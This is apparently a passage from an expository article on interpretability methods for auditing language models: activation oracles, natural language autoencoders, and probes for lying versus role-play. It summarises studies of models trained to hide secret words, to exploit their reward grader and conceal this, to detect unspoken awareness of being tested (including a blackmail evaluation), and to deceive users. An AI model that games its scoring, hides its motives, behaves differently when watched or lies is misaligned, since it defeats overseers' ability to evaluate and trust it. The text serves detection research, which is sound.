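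This control probably wouldn't catch the gender example either. An untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, so the map would fail in the untrained network and succeed in the trained one, just as it would for a real feature. We can detect the error in this example because the model never produces "the woman are" in ordinary use. A spurious link that agreed with the model's normal output would be much harder to detect.

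## Can a language model describe what an activation distinguishes?

Researchers can also train a language model to take another model's activations as input and describe their content in ordinary words. An auditor then doesn't have to choose labels, as a probe requires, or interpret a dictionary of latents. But like the flexible maps in the previous section, the language model may add information that the activation doesn't contain.

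### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle receives a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. Near the start of the network, the method adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

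h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖ lets the oracle take activations of any size but discards their length. The bright red light (4, 0) and the dim red light (1, 0) would give the oracle the same input, so no question could reveal the difference.

Training used about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the passage that the activations came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, from seven datasets. The remaining 64,000 were questions about a model with instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate.

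Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models that hid something, although the oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. On a task about hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52%.

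An oracle might answer correctly by recovering the prompt and reasoning from that, because a language model's activations almost always determine the whole prompt. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracles activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. With open models, the oracles identified facts such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 35%. Neither the sentence nor the oracles' training contained these facts, so some of the information must have come from the activations.

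The fine-tuned open models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts correctly. The gap could arise because the oracles are weak, or because the activations don't yet contain the facts when the model has processed only the name. The oracles also often guess wrongly, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, a guess can look the same as a well-founded answer.

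### Oracles with blind spots

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that training an oracle on a particular model's activations can make it worse at reading that model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to play Taboo with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same training examples for every oracle. The effect was clearest for copies that had learned to give helpful hints and had trained only on Taboo data.

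| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Word or close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

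Information about the word was still present inside the oracle. A linear probe could identify the word from the oracle's later activations, although such a probe may recognise other traces of the fine-tuning. Stronger evidence is that undoing the oracle's training only in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability, so the information must have reached those layers.

The study doesn't establish why the blind spots form. The oracle might have learned to ignore "leaf" because traces of it were present throughout the training activations, while the correct answers, which concerned other texts, didn't depend on them. The same could happen with any property that all the training activations share, including one an auditor is looking for. The evidence comes from one model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the word. Still,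 an auditor can guard against this failure by also using an oracle trained on the original model.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and using one requires the auditor to think of the right question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires neither. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modules:

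- **The activation verbalizer** is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of one token's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- **The activation reconstructor** is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a reconstruction, ĥ, of the original activation, h.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. The reward for each description is −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes descriptions with high rewards more likely.

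This objective doesn't require readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads each passage and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the passage's activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The descriptions thus start out as imitations of one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from producing unreadable text.

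They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### What a description merges

A description is a bottleneck, like an entry in a codebook. If two activations get the same description, the reconstructor must return the same vector for both, however far apart they were. The vector with the smallest average error is their average. The table shows the best possible scores for the four coloured shapes, represented as (c, s), when the verbalizer can use only certain descriptions.

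| Descriptions allowed | Best reconstructions | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" or "blue" | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| "Square" or "circle" | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| "Match" or "mismatch" | (0, 0) for both | 0 |
| Colour and shape together | All four exact | 1 |

"Match" and "mismatch" are accurate descriptions, but they score no better than an empty description because both groups have an average activation of (0, 0). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may be able to read information that a network stores non-linearly. The verbalizer may well be able to do this, but the reward encourages it to mention that information only when it helps locate the activation. For example, "match" becomes useful when combined with "red", because together they identify the red square.

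An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The text loses at most that share, because it may contain information that the reconstructor can't use. The descriptions must therefore carry some information about any property that accounts for more of the variance than that. They can completely omit a property that accounts for less, such as the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network, even if the network uses it.

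Two inputs can get the same description even though the network represents them differently. Different descriptions don't prove that the network distinguishes the inputs either, because the verbalizer's wording is partly random and can vary each time it describes the same activation. An auditor would have to collect several descriptions of each activation and check whether the two sets differ consistently.

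The reconstructor might also recover information that a person reading the description would miss, if the verbalizer encodes it in word order or phrasing. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of such encoding.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

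A model that can tell a safety test from real use may behave better during the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this distinction in Claude Opus 4.6 when the model didn't mention it. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and another model graded whether each description referred to a test. They counted the transcript as "aware" if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

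By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, its output never mentioned a test. It said it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

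A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary use is therefore better evidence against such mistakes than the 97% agreement is. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion.

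The researchers also tried to change the model's awareness of being tested. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

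In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But they point out that the results would look the same if the activations recorded only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. The experiments are evidence that the model represents the two kinds of transcript differently, but they don't show whether it represents one kind as a test.

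### False details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such claims can make an activation seem more specific than it is. If an activation records only a dynasty and the description names one of its kings, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes that king from the others.

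Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. They argue that this makes reinforcement learning an unlikely cause. But it also means that the claims didn't become more accurate as the reconstructions got much better.

Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this can't show whether a particular claim is true. The researchers advise looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. They did this when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers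 to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Information in a description can also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. In one test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that an auditor with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

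However, the NLA started from a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the hidden knowledge. A description of the motive might therefore come from the verbalizer's weights and not from the activation. Running the verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku model would help to show which. There is some evidence that the activation matters, because NLAs trained on a later layer described individual habits of the model but not the flaws in the scoring system that explained them.

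### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine an activation that occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with a description that lists these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the claim about the decision could be false or absent without affecting the score. If the claim does improve the score, its wording has moved the reconstruction closer to the activation, which a false claim could also do. They note that deleting false but related claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness.

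This objection matters much less for finding out whether an activation preserves a distinction than for claims about what the network does with it. The verbalizer receives nothing about the input except the activation, so if its descriptions consistently distinguish red objects from blue ones, the activations must differ.

Šekrst and Geld propose a check for such claims. The auditor edits one clause of a description and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the output changes as the clause predicts.

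Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used this technique. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse and its carrots with cheese, and the resulting vector changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model almost always gave an even one because the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. The researchers see this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector might act like a new instruction, so the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice but not that it is a belief.

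They also recommend separating claims that identify an activation from claims that explain it, and assuming that the error rate is at least as high for claims that can't be checked as for those that can. They are most concerned that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden aims and deception, the cases NLAs are supposed to help with.

### Describing the difference between two activations

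Two nearly merged activations may get the same description because the description has room only for what they share. An auditor could instead subtract one from the other and ask for a description of the difference. NLAs rescale their input to a fixed length, so even a tiny difference is scaled up to full size. In the toy representation (c, 0.001 × s), a red square minus a red circle is (0, 0.002), which rescales to (0, 1) and contains only shape. Rescaling magnifies noise just as much, so the auditor would also need descriptions of differences known to be meaningless, for comparison.

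Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) train only on whole activations, so it isn't obvious that they can describe differences between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four open models with analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Combining the activations at the words themselves gave descriptions that named the expected fourth word ("queen" here) 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. Where the third word's activation ("woman") never produced the answer by itself, the combination still did in 77% to 82% of descriptions. These words have clearly different meanings, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on inputs that a network nearly merges.

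They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of models fine-tuned to play Taboo. Using prompts unrelated to the game, they recovered the secret word for most of these models. The descriptions mentioned "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" whatever the secret word was, so recovering either of those words is little evidence that the method worked.

At most positions where descriptions included the secret word, they seldom mentioned that the model was hiding something. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may be too short to include both. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, with both kinds of mention most common at the same token. For a Qwen model, further training with a reward for naming the word raised the share of descriptions that included it from 9.2% to 35.8% on words left out of the training. Mentions of secrecy fell by an average of 9 percentage points.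 With Gemma-3-12B, however, the same kind of training made both kinds of mention more common on average.

An NLA may also fail on a model that has changed too much since the NLA was trained. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA for a Qwen model worked on lightly fine-tuned versions but was unusable on a version further trained extensively on code. An auditor should measure the FVE on the new model before relying on the descriptions.

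In a harder test, an AI agent had to work out from such descriptions that a model had been fine-tuned on harmful financial, medical or sports advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent scored 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with an older method that combines several ways of reading and amplifying activation differences. An agent that could only talk to the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated remarks about genre for the main finding and usually missed that the advice was harmful.

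## Can activation probes tell a lying model from one playing a role?

The agent in that last test identified the genre of the texts but missed their harmful content. Lie-detection probes can fail in a similar way, by responding to something that merely accompanies lies in their training data. If such a probe gives a lie and an honest answer similar scores, the model may have merged the two, but the probe or the examples researchers gave it may also be the cause.

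Researchers in this field usually say that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. They take its belief to be whatever it consistently says when it has no incentive to say otherwise. At least four distinctions are involved:

- True and false statements. A model can say something false by mistake, without lying.
- What a model believes and what it asserts. A model may know an answer and say "I do not know".
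- Instructed and spontaneous deception. A prompt may order the model to lie, or only give it a reason to.
- Lying and acting. A model that says the Earth is flat may be misleading a user, or playing a part the user asked for.

As before, a probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random example with a property above a random example without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

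### When two properties share a label

Even adding the word "not" to a statement can reverse a truth probe's output. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring false ones above true ones. They handled both kinds only in the middle layers. The early probes may have learned whether the things in a statement belong together. Paris and France belong together, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. In affirmative statements, belonging together always coincides with truth, so the training examples don't distinguish the two.

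*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it with a game. A system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value.

| | Prescribed answer is 1 | Prescribed answer is 0 |
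|---|---|---|
| **Flag is 1** | Ally | Rival |
| **Flag is 0** | Rival | Ally |

A truth probe should separate the rows, and a probe for the prescribed answer should separate the columns. On ally trials the two tasks have identical labels, so training on those trials alone produces the same probe for both. Testing that probe on new ally trials can't show which property it learned. A control task with random labels can't either, because the activations may well encode both properties. On rival trials, however, the labels are opposites, so a probe with accuracy a for the true value must have accuracy 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

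The model replies with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot infer the prescribed value from the letter the model is about to write.

### Where the truth stayed readable

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for deceiving rivals until it gave every rival a false answer. On rival trials, probes trained on both ally and rival trials still scored 1.000 for the true value by layer 4 and kept that score through layer 42, the last layer. Probes trained only on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 on the same last-layer activations, which on its own could wrongly suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth.

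The ally-trained probes still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16. In one training run, their score fell to 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27, and 0.000 from layer 29 on. In the other two runs, the decline had started by layer 24. Probes trained on the same examples thus followed the truth in the middle of the network and the prescribed answer near the end, perhaps because the late layers are preparing the output.

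A linear probe recovered the true value, so the last layer must contain more than the prescribed answer and the user's role, each coded as +1 or −1. If it contained only those two, the true value would be their product, like the match property of the coloured shapes, and no linear probe could recover it.

The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage came from separating the labels. They may also have read a copy of the value from the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that they weren't simply reading a copy. But no model learned to deceive reliably in that version. The original experiment also doesn't show that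 the model uses the direction these probes found, because pushing activations along it made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful.

A low score can also come from retraining the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, trained a probe on one version, and applied it to the other 14. Its scores ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while probes trained separately on each of those 14 versions scored between 0.080 and 1.000. For one version, both probes classified every ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the newly trained one scored 0.080. Keeping the probe fixed isn't always better. One fixed probe's score fell to 0.282 when it was moved from stated values to values the model had to work out, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

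Jayabahu makes five recommendations for evaluating such probes:

1. Train on both honest and deceptive contexts if labelled examples of deception are available.
2. Use one fixed probe to compare conditions, and report retrained probes beside it.
3. Vary the output symbol independently of the meaning of the answer.
4. Report how often the model deceives separately for each true value. A model that tells every rival "1" deceives half the time without responding to the truth at all.
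5. Choose token positions that correspond across different chat formats, and report the uncertainty of every score.

The first is hard to follow for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Many deception probes learn from pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for deception. Their labels record the instruction, which may differ from what the model did. With equal numbers of each prompt, the share of examples on which the two agree is

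γ = ½[(1 − h) + d]

where h is how often the model lies when the prompt asks for honesty and d is how often it lies when the prompt asks for deception. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 12% and 69% of the time, so γ was about 0.785. When γ is 1, the training data can't distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector.

When Jayabahu inserted prewritten replies that didn't mention the flag's value, and so couldn't be lies, probes still detected the instruction to deceive, scoring from 0.66 to 0.95 on new games and new wordings. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that one type of probe detected prompts that asked for deception, whether or not the model had complied. Such a probe could still flag that a model has been told to deceive.

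Models that deceive users in practice often haven't been instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two cases in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous set, scenarios gave the model an incentive to mislead, and another language model judged whether each reply was deceptive. The table gives the best scores at layer 35.

| Training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
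|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better. None of their training prompts contained an instruction to lie, so they couldn't rely on one. Luikham suggests two other explanations: spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, and noisier labels may have made the probes rely less on features of the setting.

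Telling types of deception apart was harder. A probe trained on instructed examples had to sort spontaneous replies into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. It identified only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions, while random guessing would identify 33% of each.

The model seems to represent instructed and spontaneous deception partly in the same way. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. These results come from one model and from scenarios that an AI system wrote.

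A probe can transfer poorly even if the model has a common representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on five other types of true and false statement. But a probe trained on all the types together scored high on each, so the first probe failed because its training data was too narrow.

### Eight probes and fifteen characters

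von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a citizen of Star Trek's Federation and a medieval physician. Three language models answered 1,486 questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant.

In the first test, every false answer followed a prompt that assigned a character, and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. The second test removed this shortcut by placing both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests reversed the usual relation between truth and another property:

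- **Likelihood:** the prompt shows a series of questions in which wrong answers earn points, which makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the choices are "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, and "[11]", which is wrong but obedient.

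The table gives the scores for Llama 3.3 70B. All the probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format (the researchers' adaptation) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
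| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Scenarios with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
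| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the compliance test, seven of the eight earlier probes tended to rank wrong answers that obeyed the prompt above right answers that didn't. The exception scored 0.96 on that test but completely reversed the correct ranking on the test of the character's belief. The "Did you lie?" probe had seemed to work well when the two answers followed separate prompts, but its score fell to 0.33 when both followed the same prompt.

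When the researchers inserted both answers after the ordinary prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99. Inserted answers are less natural than ones the model produced itself, but that doesn't explain the drop.

The new probe is trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements, and on questions where following the prompt gives the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is "Yes". Both answers appear in the training data, labelled as correct or incorrect, so obeying the prompt no longer predicts the label.

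Adding these examples raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00 and the same-prompt score from 0.89 to 0.98. But most of the progress on the same-prompt test came from changing where the probe reads the activations. Moving the oldest probe from the last word of a statement to the token that ends the reply raised its same-prompt score from 0.61 to 0.90.

The new probe's perfect scores on the three reversed tests are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed its training data to remove those shortcuts. On the other two models, it wasn't the best in every condition. For Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.90 on the same-prompt test, while the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.93. For Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three reversed tests but only 0.17 on the same-prompt test. Other shortcuts therefore probably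 remain undiscovered.

The study also doesn't test whether a probe can tell lying from acting. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count a character's false statements as lies, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. A probe that succeeds on their data therefore puts liars and actors in the same class.

### Does a role change what the model represents as true?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) separated truth from a character's beliefs in another way. For each of 15 historical characters, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and others on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. They scored the statements with truth probes, on a scale where the average false statement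 is 0 and the average true one is 1.

Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers in a character's voice made it adopt the character's identity 98% of the time. But this raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. When challenged, the model defended these falsehoods only 14% of the time.

The researchers compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. In such a model, the scores of false statements that excuse or deny historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a broader set. This suggests that emergent misalignment changes a model more deeply than role-play does, although the two comparisons used different statements.

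The small shift under role-play could be partly due to the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear. They also put the statements in the user's turn instead of having the model produce them. A similar probe, trained on activations at the last word of plain statements, scored only 0.61 in the same-prompt test on the same model.

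### The same words as a lie and as an honest answer

Lies about knowledge allow a stricter test, because "I do not know the answer" can be either a lie or the truth. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions they have shown they can answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, scored 0.916 on the whole set.

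The researchers built "persona directions" by subtracting the average activation for honest characters from the average for deceptive ones. One direction flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. They then kept only replies with identical wording, 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Their three main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions (0.73).

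They also built a "knowledge direction" by inserting the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. This direction scored 0.79 on the identically worded replies. It also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. Some models therefore seem to represent the difference between a false denial and an honest one, even though the persona directions mostly don't capture it. However, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so topic could explain part of the result.

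When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag 1% of honest answers, each one missed more than half of the lies on every model. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model may behave harmfully without the internal signs of deceit that a probe was trained to find.

### Crossing the factors

These studies support a procedure for deciding whether the model or the probe has merged a distinction:

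1. List the other properties that could predict the label, such as the instruction, the wording, the likelihood of the answer and the character's beliefs.
2. Collect examples of every combination, including unusual ones such as a correct answer that disobeys the prompt.
3. Train on all the combinations, but hold back whole topics and prompt wordings for testing.
4. Report separate scores for the combinations in which the properties disagree.

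Five yes-or-no properties have 32 combinations, some of which may be rare in ordinary data. If two properties agree in 95% of examples, an auditor needs about 500 examples to get 25 in which they disagree. At 99% agreement, the auditor needs about 2,500, so it is often easier to construct the rare examples than to collect them.

A score near 0 on the opposite pairing means that the probe has followed the wrong property, and it is little evidence of what the model has lost. A score near 0.5 after training on all the combinations is more informative, but a linear probe would also score near 0.5 on a distinction stored like the match property. An auditor should therefore also try strong non-linear probes on the crossed data before concluding that the model doesn't distinguish the two sides.

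The crossed data would need the same sentences in both settings to separate lying from acting. "The Earth is flat" would come once from a model that a user had asked to play a flat-earther, and once from a model with a reason to mislead the user. True sentences would also appear in both settings, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the setting alone. None of these studies made that comparison, so they don't show whether models represent a lie differently from a false statement made while playing a role.
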